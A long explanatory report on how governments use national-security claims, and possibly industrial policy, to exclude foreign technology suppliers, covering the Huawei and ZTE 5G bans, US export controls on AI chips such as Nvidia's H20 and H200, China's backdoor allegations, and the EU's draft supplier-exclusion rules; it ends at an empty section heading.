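# Security claims and industrial policy in the separation of AI chip markets

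## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

Over the past decade, governments in the West and in China have shut foreign technology companies out of parts of their markets by calling them a danger to national security. The dispute began with telecom networks, when Australia, the United States, Britain and several other Western states barred Huawei, China's biggest maker of telecom equipment, from their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks or told operators to remove Huawei equipment already installed. The dispute has since moved to AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that conducts security reviews of technology products, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was worried someone could track the chips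 and turn them off remotely.

Both events raise the question of when a security claim protects a country and when it protects an industry. The visible result is much the same whether officials feared sabotage, wanted customers for their own manufacturers, or had both motives. A foreign product leaves the market, and a domestic product or one from a friendlier country replaces it.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a product or technology abroad. The United States uses these controls to restrict its own companies' sales, and the security claim concerns the buyer rather than the product. The effect on trade is still similar, because the controls separate Chinese customers from American suppliers.

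### The terms

A *security allegation* is a public claim by a state or its officials that a foreign supplier or its product endangers national security. The CAC's statement about the H20 is one. The term leaves open whether the claim is true and whether the officials who make it believe it.

That statement combined two things that engineers distinguish. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors". A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device that someone put there on purpose, such as a secret password that a manufacturer builds into every router it sells. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a program that fails to check the length of an incoming message may let an outsider overwrite its memory. Practically every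 complex product has vulnerabilities, so finding one proves little about the company that made it. A careful manufacturer could also disguise a backdoor as a mistake. Telling the two apart therefore means establishing intent, which is a different task from testing a device.

A *kill switch* is a function that lets someone disable a device remotely, as when a phone owner locks a stolen handset. It need not be secret, and researchers have openly proposed building kill switches into AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each count down a usage allowance and check for a valid licence. Ansari says such designs still need research and development, and cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes.

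According to TRT World, the CAC pointed to American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions. Checking where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a signed message, is called *location verification*. Bills in Congress would require the Commerce Secretary to issue standards for chip security mechanisms, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service.

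A *high-risk vendor* is a supplier that a government restricts because of who can give it orders, regardless of how its products perform in tests. Britain has treated Huawei as one. Testing cannot settle the concern, because a supplier that passes today could ship a different software update next year. A Chinese official can make the same argument about Nvidia that British officials made about Huawei, because Nvidia is subject to American law.

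*Industrial policy* is state action meant to build up chosen domestic industries, here through subsidies, procurement rules or the exclusion of foreign rivals. One example is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which approved subsidies and tax breaks for making advanced chips in the United States. Two months later, the US government restricted chip exports to China, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. In 2014, China had announced its own plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Governments sometimes combine the security and industrial aims. The US agency in charge of export controls told auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that subsidies and export restrictions together protect national security while promoting American leadership in semiconductors.

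Finally, *decoupling* is the separation of two countries' supply chains and markets for a technology. Huawei's AI chips show it happening. Its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI. For the chip's successor, the Ascend 950, Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely much more on a Chinese factory and Chinese memory.

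### How an AI chip is made and sold

Companies such as Nvidia design chips and write the software for them, but own no factories and rely on contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make the chips. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, and Huawei now mainly uses SMIC, China's leading foundry. Foundries print circuits onto silicon to make the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. A chip's potential power depends largely on how many transistors the factory can fit into a given area. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next generation at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million. SMIC cannot easily close that gap because the United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the machines that print the finest circuits.

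Memory comes from other companies. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data, so the best ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea are major suppliers, and CXMT is trying to build up production in China. A packaging plant then places the logic and memory side by side on a densely wired base layer. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory this way. Epoch AI considers HBM, rather than logic, the main limit on how many chips Huawei can produce in 2026.

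Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn mount the finished chips in machines, and data centres link those machines together. Nvidia sells racks that tie 72 chips into one system. Huawei's CloudMatrix ties together 384 chips across 16 racks, in an attempt to make up for each chip's lower performance. Cloud companies, at the end of the chain, buy servers and rent out time on them. They sell *compute*, the processing power available for training and running AI models. Renting matters politically because a company in Shanghai can use an Nvidia chip in Malaysia without the chip ever entering China.

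### The chips in order of capability

American regulators rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The most capable version of Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000. The approximate figures below run from weakest to strongest and are based on the chips' specifications, many of which Epoch AI lists.

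| Chip | Designer | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 8,000 | 1.6 or 4.0, by version |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 16,000 | 4.8 |
| Blackwell B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The H20 is a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Huawei's newer chip, the 950, ranks below its older one, the 910C, probably because of manufacturing. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, and Huawei seems to have shrunk the 950's dies so that SMIC could produce enough good ones.

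TPP measures theoretical performance, which can differ from performance in use. Researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek judged that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory. Memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed when a trained model answers users' queries, and the H20 does far better at this task than its place in the table suggests. Total computing power also depends on how many chips each company makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

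### American export controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 placed controls on advanced computing chips and equipment for making them (BIS 2023). McGuire says the purpose was to hinder China from developing or running AI models at scale. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds two aims: to stop China from producing substitutes, and to limit American companies' lost revenue by letting them keep selling weaker chips there.

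The 2022 US export rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 4,800 and it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. To keep selling in China, Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips there as the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as otherwise basically identical to the originals, apart from one kind of high-precision arithmetic on the H800. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die. Nvidia responded with the H20. BIS put high-bandwidth memory sold on its own under control in December 2024. In spring 2025 it also required a licence for the H20, then approved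 sales that summer on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

Since then the controls have both loosened and tightened. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world into three tiers of access to American chips, but the new Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for exports of the H200, and in November 2026 it addressed rented compute. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H200s. The rule also requires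 licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of *diversion* there, meaning that a controlled product passes to a buyer or country it was not licensed for. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) credited the text to both the Treasury, an economic ministry, and the National Security Council, a security body. Following an executive order, American official texts now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".

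To export a product that requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other agencies. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for that product. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of the H200, and of other chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Blackwell B300 exceeds both limits. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. A great deal of trade can continue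 under a licence requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC in the six months from November 2020.

The *Entity List* names foreign companies and people that the US government has determined to be a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. The United States added Huawei in 2019. Because the restrictions apply by name, a business that a listed company sells can escape them. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese state consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

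The *foreign direct product rule* applies American export controls to goods that no American company made. Suppose Huawei designs a processor and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* gives two conditions under which the factory needs an American licence. First, the processor must derive from specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant where a major piece of equipment, such as test equipment, does. Second, the factory must know that Huawei is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes or buys. Almost all advanced chip factories use American tools, so in practice the second condition decides most cases. BIS reviews licence applications case by case for items that support only telecom equipment below the 5G level, and presumes denial for the rest.

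BIS introduced the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule in 2020 and added versions for advanced computing in 2022 and chipmaking equipment in 2024. The advanced computing version still applies worldwide. The rule's weak point is its knowledge requirement. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used other design companies as intermediaries to get TSMC to make Ascend dies.

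### Five questions for every case

The cases differ in country, product and law, so a comparison needs the same questions each time.

1. **What did the government allege?** "This chip contains a kill switch" and "this company must obey a foreign state" are different claims, and officials often slide from one to the other.
2. **What evidence did it make public?** Intelligence agencies have real reasons to keep sources secret, so silence does not show that a claim is empty. It does mean that outsiders have to take the claim on trust.
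3. **Who could check it?** The maker, the accusing government, a neutral laboratory and a customer each have different access to a product and different reasons to report what they find.
4. **What measure followed?** A request for documents, a purchasing ban, a licence requirement and an order to rip out equipment impose very different costs, and a measure can be wider or narrower than the danger that officials named.
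5. **Who gained?** Rivals of an excluded supplier nearly always gain something, even when the danger is real, so gain alone cannot prove a protectionist motive. It carries more weight when the government had already promised to build up those same rivals, or when it dropped the security objection in exchange for a trade concession.

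## Huawei and ZTE: how telecom suppliers were excluded

By the early 2010s Huawei and ZTE, both from Shenzhen, were selling telecom equipment across most of the world. Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in 1987, and the company says its employees own it. ZTE grew out of state enterprises, and a state-controlled group is still its largest shareholder. Both undercut Western makers on price, and Huawei was catching up with Ericsson of Sweden, then the biggest company in the industry. Huawei and ZTE sold very little to the large American carriers, but some small rural carriers had built whole networks with the two companies' equipment.

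### The 2012 House report

The Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives, which oversees the country's spy agencies, investigated Huawei and ZTE for 11 months and published its findings on 8 October 2012. Its staff interviewed executives and sent long requests for documents, and members questioned both companies at a public hearing. The committee did not try to review the equipment. It doubted that testing could establish whether the equipment was safe, because a modern network product contains far more code than an inspector can check, and a certificate might give operators a false sense of security.

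The allegation concerned the suppliers rather than anything found in their products. The committee concluded that Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence, and that Chinese law would require them to help the security services on request.

The published evidence was uneven. Former Huawei employees gave the committee internal documents, and one of them believed these showed the company providing network services to a cyber-warfare unit of the Chinese army. American companies described odd behaviour by Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the committee published no technical detail that an outside engineer could check, and it put some of the supporting intelligence in a classified annex. The committee also counted against the companies whatever they would not explain, such as the role of the Communist Party committee inside Huawei, and these gaps take up much of the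 public text. Even full answers could not have proved that the Chinese government would never give the companies an order.

The committee advised the government to keep both companies' parts out of sensitive systems. It advised private operators to buy from other suppliers, and the panel that reviews foreign takeovers to block any by Huawei or ZTE. It also asked trade authorities to investigate China's financial support for its telecom companies. This request had little to do with espionage, and critics could cite it as a sign that commercial concerns had shaped the inquiry. The Washington Post reported the same month that Cisco, an American router maker that competed directly with Huawei, had been circulating sales material about Huawei and national security.

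Huawei, ZTE and Chinese officials all rejected the findings within two days (Burt 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). *China Cyber Threat* (Scissors and Bucci 2012), a comment for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged Congress to take up important parts of the report but warned against using it as an excuse for protectionism.

### ZTE's ban and reprieve

The first American measure that nearly destroyed either company was an export ban on ZTE, which arose from a sanctions case rather than concerns about the safety of its equipment. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS held a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE in reserve. It imposed the ban in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and had paid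 them bonuses instead.

ZTE's phones used Qualcomm processors, and its network equipment also needed American chips. Within four weeks of the ban, the company announced it had stopped its main operations. On 13 May President Trump, who was negotiating with Beijing over tariffs, wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because China had lost too many jobs. A day later he linked the matter to the larger trade deal. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

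Senators from both parties tried and failed to restore the ban by law. Instead, Congress passed section 889 of the annual defence act, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The section stops federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and, in a later phase, from contracting with companies that use it.

The United States bargained over ZTE's punishment for the Iran shipments but never offered to drop its claim that the company's equipment endangers American networks. A Chinese negotiator had little reason to keep the two issues apart, however, because the same government had brought ZTE to a standstill in April and rescued it by July, during trade talks. The episode is good evidence that an American president would trade a restriction on a Chinese company for progress elsewhere, but only weak evidence that the worry about ZTE's equipment was a pretext, because the purchasing ban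 went ahead while Trump was being lenient with the company.

### Australia and the power of the vendor's home state

Ten days after Trump signed the defence act, Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks without naming the company. Morrison and Fifield (2018), in *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, presented the decision as advice on duties that mobile operators already had under telecom security law. The ministers pointed out that 5G would connect other critical infrastructure, including electricity and water. Scott Morrison, then treasurer and acting home affairs minister, became prime minister the day after the announcement.

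The decision depended on one sentence in the full text, which Mitch Fifield (2018), the communications minister, also posted on his own site. In it, the ministers wrote that an operator might fail in its duty if a foreign government would probably give its vendors "extrajudicial directions" contrary to Australian law. Such directions are orders that no judge has reviewed and that the vendor cannot contest. The ministers added that the government had found no combination of technical controls that would sufficiently reduce the risk.

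In 2020, Simeon Gilding, who had run signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spy agency, explained how his colleagues had reached that finding. They tried to design safeguards that would let Australia use Huawei safely. They also asked what they could do as attackers if they had the power to direct a 5G equipment supplier. They concluded that they could do a great deal without anyone noticing, and could plausibly deny it if someone did.

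Those who hold this view do not claim to have found an implant, and they consider the search for one irrelevant. They argue that a 5G network consists largely of software, which the vendor keeps updating for as long as the network runs, and that the vendor's engineers often have remote access to fix faults. Inspectors who find nothing wrong therefore learn little about the equipment after the next update. They add that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and that a Chinese company that refused a secret order would have no independent court to turn to. A government planning for a crisis also has good reason to leave the network alone until the crisis comes, so they would expect years without an incident whether or not the government intended to interfere.

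In older networks, an operator could partly protect itself from a doubtful vendor by keeping it out of the core, the central systems that route traffic and hold subscribers' data, and using its equipment only at the edge, in the antennas and base stations. The Australian agency argued that 5G removes most of this protection, because functions that used to sit in the core move outward to reduce delay. British officials disagreed, and in January 2020 they still planned to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the edge. This was an engineering dispute between close allies who shared intelligence, and it is hard to attribute to commercial interest, since neither country had a large 5G manufacturer to protect.

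The security argument for excluding Huawei is strongest on access, since nobody seriously disputes that a vendor able to update a network can also harm it. The argument is weaker on whether Beijing would use that access, because the worldwide business of China's most successful technology company would collapse if the operation were discovered. Supporters of exclusion reply that a state preparing for war might well accept that loss, and that underestimating the risk would result in a national blackout.

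The same reasoning could also apply to companies from countries other than China. ECIPE's *5G and National Security*, from a Brussels trade think tank, attributed Australia's decision to distrust between governments rather than to the trustworthiness of the vendors, and predicted that security screening would increasingly assess a foreign state's power over its companies. It compared the vendors' position to that of American online services in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA). American law also lets the government compel companies to assist in secret. The usual answer is that American companies can contest such orders in court and sometimes do, which is why the word "extrajudicial" matters so much in the Australian text.

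### The Entity List and the bill for removal

On 15 May 2019 the United States took two measures against Huawei. Trump signed an order that let the Commerce Department block purchases of telecom equipment from suppliers controlled by a foreign adversary, and Commerce announced that it was adding Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List. The order was a direct response to fears of hostile equipment in American networks. The listing restricted what Huawei itself could buy, so it affected the company's business in every country, including those that saw no danger in its products.

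Commerce justified the listing mainly with criminal charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. Again, the allegation concerned the company's conduct, not its equipment. Eight days later Trump called Huawei very dangerous from a security and military standpoint, and said in the same remarks that it might be part of a trade deal. After meeting Xi in Osaka that June, he announced that American companies could keep selling to Huawei where this posed no great national security problem. Commerce kept granting temporary licences for more than a year. In 2020 BIS tightened the controls again with the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule. Two months later Britain banned Huawei from 5G, giving the rule's effect on the company's supply chain as its reason.

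The commercial motive for the listing is better explained as an attempt to slow Huawei than as protection for American companies. American officials wanted to hold back China's leading company in a technology they thought would matter for decades. They did not need an American network maker for that, and the United States had no large one to favour, since Lucent and Motorola had sold their mobile radio network businesses to European companies years before. The listing also hurt many American businesses. Huawei said it had bought about $11 billion of goods and services from American suppliers in 2018. The immediate winners were Ericsson, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea.

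The job of removing installed equipment fell mostly to rural carriers. In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, to pay smaller carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The program, known in the industry as "rip and replace", covers costs that carriers reasonably incur to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025).

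Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) gives the first appropriation for replacing carriers' Huawei and ZTE equipment as about $1.9 billion. Approved costs came to about $5 billion, so the FCC could at first promise each carrier only about 40 cents on the dollar. Some carriers then did little because they could not afford to pay the other 60 percent to replace working equipment. In March 2025 the FCC borrowed another $3.08 billion from the Treasury to cover the gap. It repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a spectrum auction that drew winning bids of $3.572 billion.

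Carriers made progress once the funding arrived. They had completed 13 projects by the FCC's December 2025 report and 53 of 126 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most carriers had a deadline of 8 May 2026, according to the FCC's *Eighth Report to Congress* (2026), and the regulator gave extensions to most of those that missed it. More than six years after the law passed, over half the projects were unfinished, even though the government was paying and the big national networks had never used the equipment. If officials believed the danger was immediate, Congress was slow to fund the remedy. The delay is easier to reconcile with an argument like Australia's, in which the danger lies in a future crisis, though that still doesn't explain why Congress left the programme half-funded.

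### Huawei's and Beijing's reply

Huawei mainly argues that it has supplied networks in more than 170 countries over three decades and that nobody has shown it spied through them. Its Australian arm denied that Beijing controlled it and called Australia's 2018 decision unfair, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Chinese government urged Australia to "abandon political biases" and provide fair competition, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

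Huawei also tried to answer the argument about state control. It obtained an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make telecom companies install backdoors. Ren said he would rather close the company than harm a customer, and Huawei's chairman offered to sign no-spy agreements with governments. In 2019 Ren offered to sell a Western buyer a licence to all of Huawei's 5G technology, including the code, so that it could build a competitor, but no buyer came forward. With its own copy of the code, a Western company would not have depended on Huawei's updates.

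The legal opinion persuaded few critics. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued that it failed to address whether a company in China can refuse the state in practice. The promises are also weak evidence, because someone acting under a secret order would make them too. But if no statement, contract or inspection could ever count in Huawei's favour, the company is right to complain that it faces a charge it cannot answer. Those who favour exclusion mostly accept this, but they see choosing a network supplier as a purchasing decision, which requires less proof than a court judgment.

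Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. The agency was looking for links between the company and the Chinese army, and it also wanted to use Huawei equipment to spy on customers in other countries. The published documents did not include proof of such links. Chinese officials cite the operation as evidence that the United States does what it accuses China of doing. The operation also lends some support to the US accusation, since it shows that a capable intelligence service regards a telecom vendor as a route into foreign networks.

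### The public evidence of misuse

The public cases are few, and they differ a good deal in quality.

The reported case closest to the Australian argument is a 2012 intrusion into Australian telecom systems, which Bloomberg described in December 2021. Former security officials, most of them unnamed, told Bloomberg that it began with a Huawei software update containing malicious code, which copied communications traffic and deleted itself after a few days. If the account is true, this is exactly the attack one would expect from that argument. The account is specific and has many sources, but Huawei denied it, and outsiders cannot test it because no government has released the code or a technical report.

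In February 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported American officials' claim that Huawei could secretly access the interfaces that carriers build for police wiretaps. The officials had shared details with Britain and Germany but did not publish any, and Huawei denied the claim. Germany did not change its policy that year, which suggests that the intelligence was inconclusive or that Berlin had strong reasons to overlook it.

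Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building, but no published evidence showed that its equipment copied the data. The African Union denied the story and signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

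Two European cases concern whether Huawei had access to networks, not whether it used that access. In 2010, consultants warned the Dutch operator KPN that Huawei staff could have listened to any call on its mobile network, but they did not find that staff had done so. Around the same time, Vodafone found remote-login functions in Huawei equipment in Italy. Bloomberg later called them backdoors, while Vodafone called them leftover diagnostic tools that Huawei had removed. British inspectors with access to Huawei's source code also found serious flaws, which they attributed to poor engineering. The best-documented wrongdoing was in Uganda and Zambia, where The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped local security officials spy on political opponents. The paper found no sign that the employees were working for Beijing.

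None of this gives outsiders a case they can verify of Huawei using a customer's network on the Chinese state's orders. There is much better evidence that the Chinese state wants such access. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and had reached some of their wiretap systems. The hackers used stolen passwords and known flaws in equipment from Western makers such as Cisco. Supporters of excluding Huawei can cite the breach to show that Beijing has the motive officials attributed to it, and critics can reply that keeping Huawei out of the big American networks did not keep Chinese intelligence out of them.

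### Europe: from the toolbox to a binding rule

The EU's first dispute with Huawei was about prices. In 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive, prepared a trade case accusing Chinese makers of mobile network equipment of benefiting from subsidies and dumping their products, but it later dropped the case. With 5G, the EU's main concern became security. On 29 January 2020 the Commission and the member states published the 5G Cybersecurity Toolbox, a set of recommended measures for assessing and restricting suppliers.

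The toolbox named no company. Fortune (2020) reported that the criteria for judging a supplier included "a strong link between the supplier and a government" and a lack of democratic or legislative checks in its home country. The reasoning was the same as Australia's, but the result was more flexible because each state could decide which suppliers to limit and in which parts of the network. Fortune called the policy a fudge between Beijing's warnings of repercussions and American threats to cut intelligence sharing.

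Many governments gave themselves the power to restrict suppliers and then did not use it. In June 2023, 24 EU member states had adopted or were preparing laws for restricting suppliers, but 10 had imposed restrictions, according to a Commission statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. That number rose to 11 by August 2024 (Kroet, *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE*, 2024) and to 13 of 27 by January 2026 (The Next Web, *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*, 2026). Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) found legal frameworks in every EU state except Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary, though Croatia's was still a proposal.

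Germany shows why the count moved slowly. About 60 percent of its 5G radio sites still used Huawei equipment in late 2024, according to The Next Web. The government agreed with the country's three big operators that they would remove critical components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and from their radio access networks by the end of 2029. In Spain, Telefónica renewed a contract for Huawei equipment in its 5G core until 2030. The Record's *EU unveils new plans to tackle Huawei, ZTE* reports that the Spanish government canceled a €10 million Huawei contract in 2025, but only after American lawmakers said it threatened intelligence sharing.

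On 20 January 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make supplier exclusions binding. "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," she said, as quoted in De La Feld's *Critical infrastructure* (2026). The revision would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

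Under the original draft, the Commission or at least three member states could ask for an EU-wide assessment of a supply chain to identify its key assets and the threats to them. The Commission could then designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk, even if no one had found a fault in their equipment. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the list of high-risk suppliers to remove their components from key assets, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

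*China, Huawei Criticize EU Draft Cybersecurity Act Expansion* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing and Huawei objected that the draft would exclude companies without evidence and on non-technical grounds. China's trade promotion council said the plan broke World Trade Organization rules, according to *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (Xinhua, 2026). In late April China threatened countermeasures. On 4 May the Commission nonetheless recommended that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their operators' connectivity infrastructure, according to *EU recommends member states to not use Huwaei, ZTE in connectivity infrastructure* (Landauro, 2026). *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (The Next Web, 2026) describes this as roughly a repeat of the 2020 request.

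Some EU governments doubted that the EU had the authority to exclude suppliers, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. Jones Day notes that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, backed that view in an opinion in *Elisa Eesti*, a case involving an Estonian operator. In June, telecom ministers still called the exclusion mechanism the most sensitive part of the text, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Germany and Spain feared Chinese retaliation and higher costs. They also argued that AI data centres would need better telecom networks, and that shutting out Huawei would make those networks more expensive just when the EU wanted them quickly.

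*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the chief executives of 17 operators also warned in October that forced removal could drain the funds for building 5G and 6G networks. Operators have an interest in cheap suppliers, and the newspaper has one in Huawei. But the cost is real, because Nokia and Ericsson charge far more than their Chinese rivals, as DW reported in November 2025.

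European governments have since weakened the draft twice. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, citing Reuters, reported that in September they proposed a more flexible removal deadline that would reflect the level of risk and the available alternatives. In late November, Politico reported, they dropped the power to designate countries for fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that regulators will focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose influence by failing to name its adversaries.

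As of early December 2026 the revision is still a draft. The governments have yet to agree on its final text with the Parliament, and no binding EU-wide rule excludes Huawei. If the change survives, it will probably affect how officials justify their security claim more than the concern behind it. They will still worry about Beijing's power over Huawei, but they will have to give reasons specific to Huawei, which the company can dispute more easily than a judgement about its home country.

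Europe looks more protectionist than the United States or Australia if judged by who gains, because two European companies, Ericsson and Nokia, would take most of the orders. Yet Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied against the exclusion of Huawei when Sweden announced it in October 2020, because he expected China to retaliate against Ericsson.

### Ericsson and Nokia in China

China rarely announces restrictions on foreign network suppliers, so the evidence comes mostly from contracts. In a large 5G tender by China Mobile in early 2020, Ericsson won about 11 percent and Nokia won nothing. Sweden banned Huawei that October. In the next big tender, in July 2021, Ericsson's share fell to about 2 percent, while Nokia, whose home government had not banned Huawei, won about 4 percent. Ericsson reported that its sales in mainland China that spring were 2.5 billion kronor lower than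 a year earlier. The timing suggests retaliation, which is neither a security measure nor industrial policy in the usual sense, though the work still went to Huawei and ZTE.

Alongside the tenders, China has a more formal review procedure. Under rules introduced in 2020 and tightened in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must submit purchases that may affect national security to the CAC for review. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that state-backed buyers were sending their contracts with Ericsson and Nokia through such reviews. The reviews could last three months or longer, and the two companies never learned how the regulator assessed their equipment. Buyers also asked them to document every component and the proportion of Chinese content. According to figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro that the paper cited, the companies' combined share of China's mobile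 network market fell from 12 percent in 2020 to about 4 percent in 2024.

The CAC published no allegation against Ericsson or Nokia, so they have had nothing specific to rebut, whereas Huawei knows what Western officials say about it. The argument that China's security concerns are sincere mirrors the Western one. Sweden and Finland are now members of NATO, both companies update the networks they sell, and the Snowden files gave China documented reasons to distrust foreign equipment. There is also evidence of an industrial motive. The government's Made in China 2025 plan had listed next-generation telecom equipment among the industries to build up, and Huawei and ZTE already held most of the market. The question about Chinese content also fits industrial policy better than fear of spying, because a part made in Suzhou can carry a backdoor as easily as one made in Finland. A Chinese official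 could answer that local parts protect against a foreign cut-off of supplies, which is a plausible fear after the American bans on ZTE and Huawei.

In an April 2026 submission on the EU proposal, China's commerce ministry warned that it could investigate European firms and adopt reciprocal measures, according to *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology* by NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government. Ericsson and Nokia now have so little market share left to lose in China that the threat falls mainly on other European exporters, whose governments have a vote on the law.

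## Britain's Huawei inspection centre: what testing found

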